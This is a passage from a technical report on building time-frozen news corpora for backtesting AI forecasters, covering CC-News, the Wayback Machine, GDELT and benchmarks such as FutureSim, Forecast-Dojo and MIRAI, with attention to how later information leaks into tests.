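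However, the misdated copy would cause the same leak if the program removed nothing, because a forecaster could find it just as early. The rule does discard the evidence of the leak, since nine copies dated 4 March next to one dated 1 March would show that something was wrong. A builder could compare the dates within each group before deleting anything, then keep the copy that the crawler saved first.

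Lazzaroni and colleagues do not remove duplicates, partly because they want to study how stories spread between outlets. They count 507 million English articles in CC-News since August 2016, against 388 million in Factiva, a commercial news database. Many of the 507 million are probably reprints, so CC-News may not cover more events than Factiva.

### Three tests on the same collection

The three experiments use CC-News in quite different ways.

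| | OpenForesight | FutureSim | Forecast-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles available for search | 1 million | 7.36 million | 18.8 million |
| Sources | 60 | 141 | Any outlet whose articles pass the filters |
| How the forecaster searches | One automatic search per question, five passages | As many searches as it likes, five passages each | Repeated searches and full articles, up to 400 tool calls |
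| Main test | 302 questions | 330 questions | 230 events, several dates each |

Chandak and colleagues built OpenForesight mainly to train forecasters. A language model drafted three training questions for each of about 248,000 articles from five outlets, and filters cut the roughly 745,000 drafts to about 52,000. Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied three quarters of the articles. Over 40% of the questions that had passed the first checks contained their own answer, even though the model had been told not to reveal it. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the wording.

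After training on the cleaned questions, an 8-billion-parameter model achieved a better Brier score on the test questions than gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times larger. The test questions came from different outlets than the training questions, so the model had not simply learned the habits of particular newspapers. The gain in accuracy from retrieval levelled off after about five passages.

FutureSim distinguishes the effect of fresh news from that of good searching. In the standard simulation, GPT-5.5 answered 24.8% of the questions correctly. When Goel and colleagues stopped adding articles after the first simulated day, accuracy fell to 17.9%. In another version, they asked GPT-5.5 each question separately, one day before it resolved, with all the news up to then, and accuracy rose to 31.2%. When they replaced the model's own research in this version with a single search for the question's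 title, accuracy fell by about half.

A model thus did about as well with a poor search of a fresh corpus as with a thorough search of a stale one. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed, but it suggests that a backtest score depends on the search tool as well as the corpus and the model. The 31.2% may also include some leaked answers, since FutureSim is most exposed to overwritten pages on the day before a question resolves.

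Forecast-Dojo provides the clearest comparison between forecasts with and without research. Most of its events have more than two possible outcomes, so Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for all outcomes. The score runs from 0 to 2, with lower still better, and is not comparable with the ordinary Brier scores in earlier sections. The table shows five of the twelve models.

| Forecaster | Without research | With research |
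|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Research improved all twelve models' scores by between 0.10 and 0.20. For the weakest models, part of the gain comes from how failed forecasts are scored. Ye and colleagues substitute equal probabilities when a model fails to produce a usable forecast, and gpt-oss-120b failed in 19% of its attempts with research. Its forecasts without research were worse than equal probabilities, so failing helped its score. As a rough estimate, this accounts for about 0.02 of its 0.197 improvement. Ye and colleagues also kept only events for which the corpus held enough evidence, so the gain from research would probably be smaller on an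 unselected set of events.

The best result, 0.546 for GPT-5.6 Sol with a notebook carried from one forecast date to the next, is still worse than the market's 0.498. The gap grows as events unfold. Between the first and last third of an event, the market's score improved from 0.597 to 0.438, while the models' average improved only from 0.670 to 0.606. Traders can use sources outside the corpus, and the models may also use what they find poorly. Ye and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations, but they are evidence against widespread leakage. If many articles revealed outcomes early, the models should have caught up with the market towards the end.

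Ye and colleagues also used Forecast-Dojo for training. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on the recorded research of a larger one, which improved the smaller model's score from 0.924 to 0.749. Despite this large gain, the model scored only slightly better than assigning equal probabilities would.

In FutureSim, Goel and colleagues compared models with Polymarket on a few matching questions. GPT-5.5 was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and the Portuguese presidential run-off, and clearly behind it on the Grammy awards and a British by-election. Its forecasts of who would become prime minister of Nepal lagged the market, which Goel and colleagues attribute to a corpus that is less fresh and lacks social media posts. A few markets are too small a sample to show whether the models or the market forecast better.

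### Why FutureSim has so little new material

Forecast-Dojo's 18.8 million articles cover 457 days, or about 41,000 a day. In FutureSim, 244,000 articles arrive over 88 simulated days, or about 2,800 a day. Much of the difference must come from the choice of sources, because FutureSim takes articles from 141 outlets and Forecast-Dojo sets no such limit.

But FutureSim's own supply of articles also shrinks. The 7.12 million articles available on its first day date from January 2023 to December 2025, or about 6,500 a day. During the test, the daily rate is less than half that. Goel and colleagues report the totals but do not explain the fall.

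Lazzaroni and colleagues observe a drop across all of CC-News from about mid-2023. The most likely cause is that publishers blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. OpenAI announced its own crawler in August 2023 and Google published a new opt-out setting in September, which prompted many publishers to review which crawlers they admit. A number of them then blocked CCBot in robots.txt, the file where a website lists what crawlers may fetch. Lazzaroni and colleagues do not claim to have proved the link, since they did not check whether each outlet's articles stopped when its block began.

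The events of 2023 can hardly explain all of FutureSim's decline, though. If its sources had supplied 2,800 articles a day from August 2023 onwards, they would have needed about 22,000 a day in the first seven months of that year, eight times as many, to reach 7.12 million by December 2025. Lazzaroni and colleagues describe the drop in CC-News only as "noticeable", so a fall of that size seems unlikely. More probably, some of FutureSim's larger sources blocked the crawler later, which is consistent with Chandak and colleagues' remark that many established outlets have barred crawling since 2025. A count of articles by outlet and month would settle the question.

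It's unclear how much the thinner supply affects forecasts. None of the three experiments ran the same questions against corpora of different sizes.

### Publishers that keep the crawler out

Chandak and colleagues report that Reuters and the Associated Press, two of the largest news agencies, do not allow even Common Crawl to copy their sites. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received, explaining that many users of its data were unaware of these requests. It has since marked the announcement as obsolete. According to Press Gazette, the registry includes Reuters, the Associated Press, the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Washington Post and Le Monde. A single entry from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, covers more than 900 news websites.

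An opt-out applies to future crawling, as MediaPost notes, so articles that Common Crawl saved earlier remain in the archive. A corpus for 2021 may therefore contain outlets that are missing from a corpus for 2026. If a forecaster scores worse on recent questions, the cause may be a poorer corpus rather than harder questions. Other newspapers reprint agency reports, so the loss is smaller than the list of names suggests. But a reprint may appear later than the original, and it will also be missing if the newspaper blocks the crawler.

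Blocking also affects which questions a test contains. Chandak and colleagues could only take test questions from outlets that still allowed crawling. Goel and colleagues wrote all 330 FutureSim questions from Al Jazeera articles, partly because CC-News contains so many of them. International politics and armed conflict make up about half of the questions, and US politics 6%.

Lazzaroni and colleagues state that CC-News lacks articles behind paywalls. However, an investigation by The Atlantic in November 2025 found that Common Crawl had supplied millions of paywalled articles to AI companies, according to PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl the AI training data backdoor*. The crawler gets past some paywalls because it never runs the code that checks for a subscription in a browser. Both accounts can be partly right, because some websites send the full article and then hide it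 with such code, while others send only the opening paragraphs to anyone who hasn't logged in. A builder therefore needs to check whether a given subscription newspaper is present.

### Can a published crawl change?

Someone who rebuilds a frozen corpus years later should get the same result, which requires that Common Crawl not change its old files. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that the organisation says it does not edit published archives. When a publisher objects, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools. It also says its storage logs show no change to any content file since 2016.

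The Atlantic's investigation also found no modifications since 2016, and presented this as evidence that Common Crawl had ignored removal requests. Common Crawl and its critics agree that there were no modifications, so this finding is fairly safe to rely on.

Ye and colleagues processed complete files, so anyone who repeats their work with the same 7,163 files should get the same articles. Someone who builds a corpus by looking up individual pages through the public search tools may find fewer of them each year, even though the files have not changed.

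The files may not stay unchanged. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, News/Media Alliance accuses the organisation of failing to remove articles it had already copied. Digital Content Next, another publishers' association, has sent a legal letter alleging copyright infringement. Search Engine Land reports that the association also claims in the letter that Common Crawl told some publishers it was complying with their requests and later cited technical costs and delays. If such pressure leads Common Crawl to delete old articles, a corpus rebuilt afterwards will have gaps that the original did not.

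A builder can prepare for this by keeping a private copy of the files and publishing a list of their contents. The Infini-News dataset records each article's source file, capture time and a digital fingerprint of its content. With such a list, a later researcher can tell which articles have disappeared or changed, even if copyright prevents the builder from sharing the text.

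## Wayback Machine captures

The Wayback Machine saves many pages repeatedly, which CC-News seldom does. This makes it useful for pages that keep changing, such as the database of North Korean missile launches in El Lahib and colleagues' audit. The tester must query the archive correctly to get a copy from before the as-of date.

### Looking up a page by address and date

A user gives the Wayback Machine a web address and a date and receives a saved copy of the page. Each copy has its own address, which includes the capture time as a 14-digit number. The Internet Archive's help page *Using the Wayback Machine* gives the example of a copy of Yahoo's homepage with the number 20000229123340, which the crawler saved on 29 February 2000 at 12:33:40.

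The lookup relies on a capture index, a plain table with one line for each saved file. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service for institutions, documents its own version of this index, which runs on an adapted copy of the main archive's software. Three of the columns are especially useful for a backtest:

- the capture time
- the status code, a number that shows whether the website delivered the page (200) or an error (404, for example)
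- the digest, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file's content

A program can query this index for all captures of an address between two dates. A tester can request everything up to the as-of date, discard the error pages and take the last remaining capture. The range includes both endpoints, so an upper limit without a time probably includes captures from that whole day. A tester whose cutoff is midnight at the start of the as-of date should specify the exact time.

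The digest can help show whether an old capture is out of date. If a capture from before the as-of date and one from after it have the same digest, the file was almost certainly the same in between. Different digests are weaker evidence that the article changed, because a new advertisement can change the file without changing the article.

### The nearest capture may be from the future

The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine APIs* describes a simpler lookup, used by many programs, that takes an address and a date and returns a single "closest" capture. The description does not state whether this capture can be later than the requested date, but its example suggests that it can. A request for 1 January 2006 returns a copy saved at 06:43 that morning, after the requested day had begun. DataFire, which publishes software for using this lookup, lists an explicit setting for the direction of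 the search, with the values "before", "after" and "either" (the default).

Suppose the as-of date is 1 March and the archive has captures of a page from 10 February and 3 March. The lookup returns the 3 March copy because it is two days from the as-of date, while the other is 19 days away. If the question is about a vote on 2 March, the 3 March copy may contain the result. A backtest must therefore use the 10 February copy.

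This error is common. If the archive saves a page every g days and the as-of date falls at a random point between two captures, the later capture is nearer half of the time. In those cases, it lies g/4 days after the as-of date on average. For a page saved every 20 days, half of all lookups would return a copy saved after the as-of date, on average five days later. Taking the last earlier capture avoids this, but that copy predates the as-of date by g/2 days on average, or ten days in this example.

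Real captures are unevenly spaced, which probably makes the error worse for the pages that matter most. Sawood Alam, a researcher at the Internet Archive, explains in its *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) that the Archive finds new pages partly through news monitoring services and Wikipedia's stream of edits. Anyone can also save a page by hand. An obscure page may therefore get most of its captures after an event has drawn attention to it. If no earlier copy exists, the lookup returns a later one, however late, although the correct result for a backtest is no copy.

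DataFire's "before" setting would solve the problem, but it isn't in the Internet Archive's own description, which was last updated in 2013. It is safer to choose the capture from the index, or at least to compare the 14-digit timestamp in the returned URL with the as-of date.

*HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, Nelson and Sanderson, 2013) defines Memento, a common method for requesting old versions of pages from the Wayback Machine and other web archives. Each archive sets its own rule for which capture to return. It may return the nearest one in either direction or the nearest one before the requested date, and the capture's date may differ significantly from the one requested. Memento also lets a program request a list of all captures, from which the tester can choose.

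According to the Internet Archive's help page, a link on a saved page leads to the closest available capture of the linked page, which may be from a later date. If there is no capture, the Wayback Machine looks for the page on the live web, so a forecaster could go from a 10 February capture to today's news in one click. The help page is partly out of date (it still recommends a toolbar from Alexa Internet, a company that has closed), so the archive may no longer fall back on the live web. Even so, a tester should check the date of every page the forecaster opens, not just the first.

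### Pages assembled from different days

A web page usually consists of several files. The main file holds most of the text and refers to others that contain images, layout instructions, programs or data. Web archives save the main file first and the others some time later, as Jones, Nelson and colleagues explain in *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014). When a user opens the saved page, the archive assembles it from its captures of each file.

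Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2014), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence*, found that archives had saved some embedded files up to several years before or after a page's main file. The displayed page typically shows only the main file's date, so a tester who checks that date can admit a page from before an election with a results map from after it.

An archived page is *temporally coherent* if all its parts fit a single moment. *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015) measured coherence under two methods of choosing captures. At most 38.7% of pages were coherent, and at most 17.9% were both coherent and complete. Filling in missing files from other archives made pages 3.1% to 4.1% more complete on average, but less coherent.

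These rates probably overstate the danger for a forecaster that reads only text, because a layout file from the wrong year changes how a page looks but reveals nothing about an election. But the figures are more than ten years old, and many websites now load poll averages, sports scores or whole articles as separate data, which is the case Klimin warns about. A tester can either keep only the main file, which has a single capture time, and lose some text, or look up the capture time of every embedded file and remove any captured after the as-of date.

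Wikipedia has a similar problem even though it stores every revision of its articles. Jones and colleagues found that MediaWiki, the software behind it, showed old revisions with the current versions of their images. A forecaster that can interpret images might open a March revision of an article about a war and see a map of the front line as it stood in September. A corpus that contains only the text of old revisions avoids this.

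### Finding the addresses

Every lookup so far starts from an address the tester already knows. The Wayback Machine cannot search the text of its saved pages. Its Site Search only finds homepages, using the words in links that point to them, and ranks the results partly by how many times the archive has saved each site. That count includes captures made after the as-of date, so a site that became important later moves up the list.

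According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN, 2021), users can also search for keywords in the URLs of a given site's pages, or search the full text of a few special collections. Neither option would let a forecaster search the whole archive for polls on the New York mayoral race.

*How to Search the Internet Archive Without Indexing It* (Kanhabua, Kemkes and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that sent the user's query to Bing, then linked each result to its captures in the Wayback Machine. This is convenient for a historian, but it leaks later knowledge into a backtest because Bing chooses and ranks the URLs by their relevance today.

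Such a list favours the present in another way. When Kanhabua and colleagues searched for Angela Merkel on 20 August 2015, the top results were long-lived pages, such as her Wikipedia article, and news stories no more than a day old. A tester with an as-of date in 2013 could have used that list to find old versions of the long-lived pages, but not news stories from 2013.

Current search results also tend to omit pages that have disappeared. The Internet Archive checked 5.4 million addresses from a Pew Research Center study and found that it held copies of about 72% of them, including 56% that were still online and 16% that were gone. A current search engine would therefore be unlikely to find the missing pages, which make up more than a fifth of the archived pages in this sample.

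A saved newspaper homepage is a better place to start, because a capture from 28 February links to the stories that the editors thought important that day, without the benefit of hindsight. The tester can collect the links and look up the last capture of each article before the as-of date. This finds only stories that were on the homepage when the crawler visited, from newspapers that the tester thought to include. Dated lists of addresses, such as the one in CC-News, can add more.

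In a similar study, the Internet Archive extracted about 88,000 links to other websites from the 2013 New York Times pages in its collection. About 40% of the links were dead, and the archive held copies of 96% of those pages. Alam cautions that the archive is more likely to hold a page if it also holds a page that links to it. The 96% includes copies from any date, so the share with a copy from before a given as-of date must be lower.

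The list of addresses can reveal events after the forecast date, because news websites often put words from the headline into the address. The tester should therefore hide any address that has no capture from on or before that date.

### Which pages the archive holds

Kanhabua and colleagues also measured how coverage depends on a topic's popularity. They ranked the subjects of English Wikipedia articles by page views and took groups of 1,000 from different points in the ranking. They searched Bing for each subject and counted how many of the results the Wayback Machine had saved.

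| Popularity rank of the subjects | First page of results | Fifth page of results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| 100,001 to 101,000 | 81% | 66% |
| 500,001 to 501,000 | 70% | 52% |
| 1,000,001 to 1,001,000 | 59% | 46% |
| 2,000,001 to 2,001,000 | 48% | 42% |
| 4,000,001 to 4,001,000 | 29% | 41% |

For the least popular subjects, coverage was worse on the first page of results than on the fifth. Kanhabua and colleagues suggest this is because Bing puts recent pages first and the archive takes much longer to save less popular pages. Most forecasting questions concern well-known subjects, so the top rows are probably more relevant to a backtest, though a question about a famous company may depend on an obscure court filing.

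The table is about ten years old, and it too counts copies from any date. The Internet Archive's figure of 72% is more recent but may overstate coverage, because much of the Pew sample came from Common Crawl, and the Internet Archive has added Common Crawl's recent data to the Wayback Machine. A tester who combines the two archives also gains less than their sizes suggest, because they overlap. Alam lists paywalls, login pages, websites that block crawlers and pages that depend heavily on JavaScript among the reasons for gaps.

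Alam's analysis doesn't break coverage down by country, so a tester with questions about Nepalese politics, for example, would have to check the main Nepalese news sites one by one. The capture index makes this fairly easy.

### The drop in news captures in 2025

Until spring 2025, the Wayback Machine saved the homepages of large news sites many times a day. According to Mashable (2025), it captured CNN's homepage 34,524 times between 1 January and 15 May, or about 256 times a day. Over roughly the next five months, it captured the page 1,903 times, or about a dozen times a day.

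Captures also fell across the news industry. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*, counted captures of 100 news homepages for Nieman Lab, a website about journalism. Their totals, which Gizmodo quotes, fell by 87%, from 1.2 million between 1 January and 15 May to 148,628 between 17 May and 1 October. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told them that some archiving projects had broken down in May, and that the archive had saved some of the missing captures but not yet indexed them. A later count may therefore find a smaller fall.

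Even after the fall, the 100 homepages averaged about 11 captures a day each, which is enough for many backtests. If those captures were evenly spaced, the last one before a given moment would be about an hour old on average, which is recent enough for a question that resolves in a month.

Some outlets were captured far less often than the average. The Kyiv Post, a Ukrainian newspaper in English, went from 85 captures a day to one, according to an extract from the Nieman Lab report on Briefly. If captures were evenly spaced, the latest copy would be about 12 hours old on average, up from eight or nine minutes. In practice the archive missed whole days, and it has no Kyiv Post homepage from the day of a major attack in September. The next capture came more than 24 hours after the attack. The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately* mentions a similar gap for Oregon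 Public Broadcasting on the day President Trump ordered the National Guard to Portland.

These counts cover only homepages, and the archive may have saved the articles separately. But a tester who relies on homepages to find articles will miss any story that was added to a homepage and removed between two captures.

### News sites that block the archive

Publishers have since begun to block the archive because they fear that AI companies will train models on its copies of their articles (Lozo, 2026). In January 2026, Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites in nine countries that disallowed at least one of four Internet Archive crawlers in robots.txt. USA Today Co., the largest newspaper group in the United States, owned 87% of them, or about 210 sites, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

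Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) reports that the number of blocking sites had reached 382 by May. Of these, 342 were local outlets, and 93% of the sites were in the United States. Most of the blocking sites are regional newspapers that belong to five large American groups, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. A summary by jaredwiener, *Over 340 local news outlets block Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*, lists McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing among the chains.

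heise online describes the change as an increase of more than 50% in the number of sites that block the archive. Some of that increase may come from the method. In May, Nieman Lab checked for more crawlers than in January and added some sites by reading their robots.txt files individually, so it may have found older blocks that the first count missed.

Large national outlets also limit archiving. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites an analysis by Originality AI, a maker of AI-text detectors, that found 23 major news sites block the archive's main crawler. The New York Times restricts the archive too, as does Reddit, where a forecaster might look for early reports and opinions. The Guardian allows the crawler but keeps its articles out of the archive's lookup service and public interface, so copies may exist that a tester can't easily retrieve.

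The Guardian is also on Common Crawl's opt-out list, so a tester cannot count on one archive to fill the gaps in the other. The gaps will probably affect questions about American state and local politics most, because the blocks are concentrated among local newspapers and few other outlets cover the same events.

### Keeping the copies

The Wayback Machine's holdings change, so looking pages up in it during a test does not provide a frozen corpus. According to the Internet Archive's *Why can't I see the Web page I archived recently?*, a newly saved page can appear for a few hours or days, vanish, and return when the archive moves it to a longer-term index. Website owners can also ask the archive to exclude their pages, including old ones. Two runs of the same backtest a month apart may therefore find different documents. To prevent this, the tester has to download the chosen captures once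 and run every test on the stored files.

Security researchers have questioned the integrity of archived copies. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, by Aturban, Klein and Van de Sompel, discusses how hard it is to check whether a copy has stayed the same.

El Lahib and colleagues did not test retrieval from the Wayback Machine, so their study does not show how many leaks its captures would remove from a real backtest. They did publish their questions, search queries and retrieved addresses, which would make a comparison with date-filtered search fairly easy. A tester could look up the last capture of each of the 38,879 Google results from before its question opened, count how many results have one, and have the same judge grade those copies. Running the forecaster on the copies would then show how the score changes. The addresses would still come from a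 search engine with access to later information, so the experiment would measure retrieval leaks and coverage gaps but would not remove any ranking leak.

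## GDELT, dated news datasets and forum archives

A tester can keep hindsight out of the choice of articles by starting from web addresses that a program recorded at the time, instead of using a modern search engine. The GDELT Project (Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) monitors news around the world by machine and publishes the results for free. Its data guide, *Querying, Analyzing and Downloading*, describes the Global Frontpage Graph, a list of the links that a program records every hour from the homepages of 50,000 major news outlets. For an as-of date of 28 February, a tester could take the links recorded by then and look up each article's last capture before that date in the Wayback Machine.

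Forecasting researchers more often use GDELT's event database, which reduces news articles to short coded records.

### What an event record holds

GDELT's software reads an article, looks for statements that one party did something to another, and writes each one as a line in a table. The GDELT Project's *Data Format Codebook V 1.03* (2013) lists 58 fields for each line in the daily files. These matter most for a backtest:

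| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Day | The date on which the event took place |
| Actor 1 and Actor 2 | Who acted and on whom, with codes for country and role |
| Event code | The type of action |
| Mentions, sources and articles | How much coverage the event received |
| Date added | The date on which GDELT added the record |
| Source address | The web address of one article that reported the event |

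The event codes come from CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), a catalogue of more than 300 kinds of political action. Code 02 is an appeal, 025 is an appeal to yield, and 0251 is an appeal to ease administrative sanctions.

A GDELT event record leaves out most of what a forecaster would want to know. The severity score depends only on the type of event, so a riot of ten people gets the same score as a riot of 10,000. The software also labels actors from a fixed dictionary, so a group that an article calls "radicalized terrorists" is recorded as insurgents if the dictionary lists it that way. If an article mentions only unidentified gunmen, the actor's country may stay blank.

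### The event's date and the date of the record

A backtest that uses GDELT has to filter records by the date they were added, which serves the same purpose as a web page's capture time. Suppose a newspaper reveals on 10 March that two foreign ministers met in secret on 1 March. GDELT dates the event 1 March but adds the record on 10 March. If a tester sets an as-of date of 5 March and filters by event date, the forecaster will see a meeting that was still secret.

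According to the GDELT Project's guide, more than 97% of events are reported within 24 hours, so the mistake of filtering only by event date goes unnoticed most of the time. GDELT Cloud, a service that offers coded events for download, gives more detailed figures for its own data in its *Bulk export schema*. Of 42,603 events in July 2026, its system coded 79.4% within a day of the event's date, 98.6% within two days and 99.2% within seven. The documentation warns testers not to filter on the event's date alone, because about 1.4% of events arrive more than two days late.

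That is roughly 600 events in a month. They may be disproportionately important, since events that come to light late are often ones that somebody tried to hide. Any count made soon after the month ends also misses the events that nobody has reported yet.

The version of the data determines how precisely a tester can set the cutoff. The original daily files give only the day on which GDELT found an event, and GDELT posts each file by 6 a.m. US Eastern time the next day. A forecaster using these files on 5 March would have had events found up to 4 March. The newer version, GDELT 2.0, updates every 15 minutes. For events before April 2013, GDELT sorted its files by the date of the event, so the file name doesn't show when the news came out.

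GDELT's other main table, the Global Knowledge Graph, lists the people, places and themes in each article. Its date field follows a different convention. According to a copy of the codebook in the documentation for a software library, Hackage's *gdelt-0.1.0.0*, the field gives the publication date, which GDELT does not shift to the date of the event. All rows in a file share the same value, so in practice it is probably the time of GDELT's own update rather than a time taken from each website. That would make it safer for backtesting than a publication date stated by the website.

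### Records that change after they are added

Filtering on the date added selects the right records, but their contents may have been updated since. According to GDELT Cloud, its system overwrites a row when a later article gives a more exact location, or when the system identifies a participant it could not name before. It keeps no history of the earlier values, so a tester who requests everything coded by 5 March may get details that were added after that date.

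The difference is usually harmless, but it matters for fields that reflect how important an event turned out to be. According to the GDELT Project's codebook, an event's number of mentions grows as later articles refer back to it, for instance on the anniversary of a bombing. Suppose a forecaster asks for the ten most-mentioned events of the past week. If the table includes later mentions, a border incident that led to a war a month later will rank near the top, even though it was one of hundreds of incidents on the day it happened. Filtering by date would not catch this ranking leak.

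In 2013, the daily files left out these later updates, so a file saved on its release day held only the counts known at the time. The best protection against revisions is to save each file when it appears. GDELT Cloud also publishes a digital fingerprint of each file and states that re-exporting an unchanged month produces identical bytes. If the fingerprint changes, the tester knows the data changed and can compare the new file with the saved copy to find the revised rows.

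### Why records without text bring the leak back

A GDELT event record can show that Australia criticised China on 14 November, but not what the criticism was about. To find out, a forecaster can open the web address in the record, which returns the page as it stands today. Even if the event record is perfectly dated, that page can have any of the leaks that El Lahib and colleagues found in date-filtered search, including rewritten text and boxes with links to newer stories. For articles from BBC Monitoring, the record has no address, only the words "BBC Monitoring".

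GDELT publishes some excerpts from articles. One dataset records quoted statements from news in 152 languages, and another gives up to 600 characters of context around each place name in English-language coverage since April 2017. GDELT probably extracts these passages when it first processes an article. If so, they're less likely than the live page to contain later edits, though they're a poor substitute for the full text.

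The Global Difference Graph is more useful as a check. GDELT rescans every news article after 24 hours and again after a week, compares it with the original, and records any changes. A tester who has to download the text late could discard every article with a recorded change. This would catch a match preview that the website overwrites with the score a few days later. It would miss anything rewritten after the first week, such as the long-running list of North Korean missile launches, though GDELT may not cover pages of that kind.

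### MIRAI

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAI*, built an agent test on GDELT's records. (They are a different team from Forecast-Dojo's.) The task is to predict how one country will act towards another on a given day. A query has the form

(t + l, s, ?, o)

where t is the current date, l the number of days ahead, s the country that acts and o the country it acts on. The forecaster fills in the question mark with a list of event codes. In one example, it stands at 17 November 2023 and has to predict what Australia will do towards China the next day. News reports that Australia's leader had visited China and agreed to ease tension suggest cooperation. The actual record for the day was more criticism.

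The forecaster can search 991,759 event records and 296,630 news articles from January to November 2023, and it can write short programs to analyse them. The 705 test queries all concern November. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted codes that were right (precision, P) with the share of actual codes that the forecaster predicted (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Higher is better, with a maximum of 100 when both shares are percentages.

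| What the forecaster uses | F1, 20 broad categories | F1, detailed codes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, immediate answer | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| Nothing, step-by-step reasoning | 26.7 | 10.5 |
| News articles only | 21.8 | 5.4 |
| Event records only | 41.4 | 26.9 |
| Both | 44.2 | 29.6 |

(The introduction to MIRAI credits the 29.6 to GPT-4o, while the description of the experiment names GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model.)

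To prevent leaks, Ye, Hu and colleagues aligned the date of each event with the publication date of the news about it. This handles events that are reported late, such as a secret meeting that comes to light nine days afterwards. The article text is harder to verify, because they selected events for the whole period before downloading the articles. That order suggests that many pages were months old when they were saved, so an article from January could include text added later.

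The scores suggest that this did little damage. With news articles alone, the model did worse than when it reasoned step by step without any tools, so it can't have found many answers in them. A stronger model might find more in the same articles, whether useful evidence or leaked answers.

Another weakness is that the same software produces both the questions and the evidence. If GDELT consistently miscodes a certain kind of trade dispute as a threat, the error will appear in both the October records and the November answers. A forecaster that has learned the pattern gets credit for predicting the error. This may be part of why event records helped so much more than news, though countries also tend to repeat their past behavior.

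The forecaster can also infer from each query that something happened, because every query concerns a pair of countries that had at least one widely reported event on the day in question.

### Errors, duplicates and gaps in GDELT

MIRAI's cleaning steps give an idea of how noisy the records are. Ye, Hu and colleagues dropped the most detailed event codes because they contain more extraction errors. They kept only events with at least 50 mentions in a day, to filter out unreliable sources, and raised the threshold to 100 mentions and five downloaded articles for the test queries. Of 7,385 different events in November 2023, 2,136 passed. They didn't trust the other 71% enough to score a forecaster on them, though some may have been real but obscure events.

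The same steps show that the 991,759 GDELT records describe only 59,161 different events, or about 17 records per event. Two records count as the same event if they agree on the day, the two countries and the type of action. Some matching records are repeated reports of one incident, and others are separate incidents that look alike at this level of detail. Anyone who writes a question about the number of events, such as how many protests there will be in a month, has to specify how to count matching records. The codebook also mentions a very small number of records with duplicate identification numbers, which a tester can discard.

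GDELT's coverage varies over time and between languages. The volume of news it can monitor has grown so much that the project publishes daily totals by which users can divide event counts. Without that correction, a forecaster comparing 2015 with 2025 would see an apparent rise in unrest wherever newspapers went online. GDELT 1.0 also omits events from reports in the 65 languages that GDELT 2.0 translates, so a corpus built on the older version contains much less local reporting.

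Outages also leave gaps in the data, such as the one of about 17 days that Klimin filled from other archives. A forecaster whose as-of date falls at the end of such a gap sees little or no news from the previous two weeks and may conclude that a crisis has calmed down. The tester should count records per day before choosing as-of dates. GDELT Cloud makes this easier for its own files by listing how many days of each month they cover.

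### ForecastQA and Autocast

Researchers paired questions with dated news well before language models could run their own searches. For *FORECASTQA* (2020), Jin, Khanna and colleagues had crowd workers write and check 10,392 multiple-choice questions about events. To answer each one, a model may use only news from before a given date. Most automated forecasting at the time relied on tables of numbers or coded events like GDELT's, and Jin and colleagues wanted to test whether a model could forecast from ordinary text.

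Autocast followed in 2022. Tao and colleagues describe it as pairing questions from forecasting tournaments with a collection of news indexed by date. The tournaments improved on ForecastQA because people had written the questions to be forecast and had recorded their own forecasts along the way, so a model's forecasts could be compared with human forecasts made at the same time.

According to the comparison in Forecast-Dojo, the model does not do its own research in either dataset. That made sense for the models of the time, but it means a developer would learn little about a modern agent from a good result, because modern agents spend most of their effort deciding what to look for.

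The larger problem is that the questions are old. The answers to ForecastQA's questions were known by 2020, and Autocast's scored questions had resolved by 2022. Current models have trained on text from years after both, so they may answer correctly from memory even when the news they can search is frozen. Developers can still use the old article collections to compare search tools, for example by checking how often each tool finds an article relevant to the question.

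A dataset that is no longer updated stays useful for perhaps a year or two. CC-News keeps growing, so a builder can write new questions for each new generation of models.

### Licensed news archives

A commercial database such as Factiva could supply articles from some of the newspapers and news agencies that block public crawlers. Whether it is safe for a backtest depends on how the supplier keeps its records, which a tester should ask about before paying.

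If the supplier records when it received each article, that time can serve as the capture time. A date copied from the newspaper is only a publication date and has the same weaknesses as any other. A print edition's date may also be later than the story's appearance online, in which case using it would withhold the article from the forecaster for some hours after it was available.

Corrections can also leak later information into an archive. Suppose a newspaper reports on 3 March that a minister will resign, and on 6 March corrects the article to add that she has decided to stay. If the archive replaces the original but keeps the date of 3 March, it has the same leak as a live web page, and the leak is harder to spot because users expect an archive to be fixed. Storing the correction as a separate document avoids the problem. A tester could check whether an archive replaces articles by downloading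 a few hundred recent ones and comparing them with copies downloaded a month later.

A licence to read articles usually doesn't include the right to publish them, so other researchers can repeat the test only if they buy access too. As with CC-News, the builder can still publish a list of the articles with their timestamps and fingerprints, so that anyone with the same licence can rebuild the corpus.

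### Hindcast: a frozen copy of Reddit

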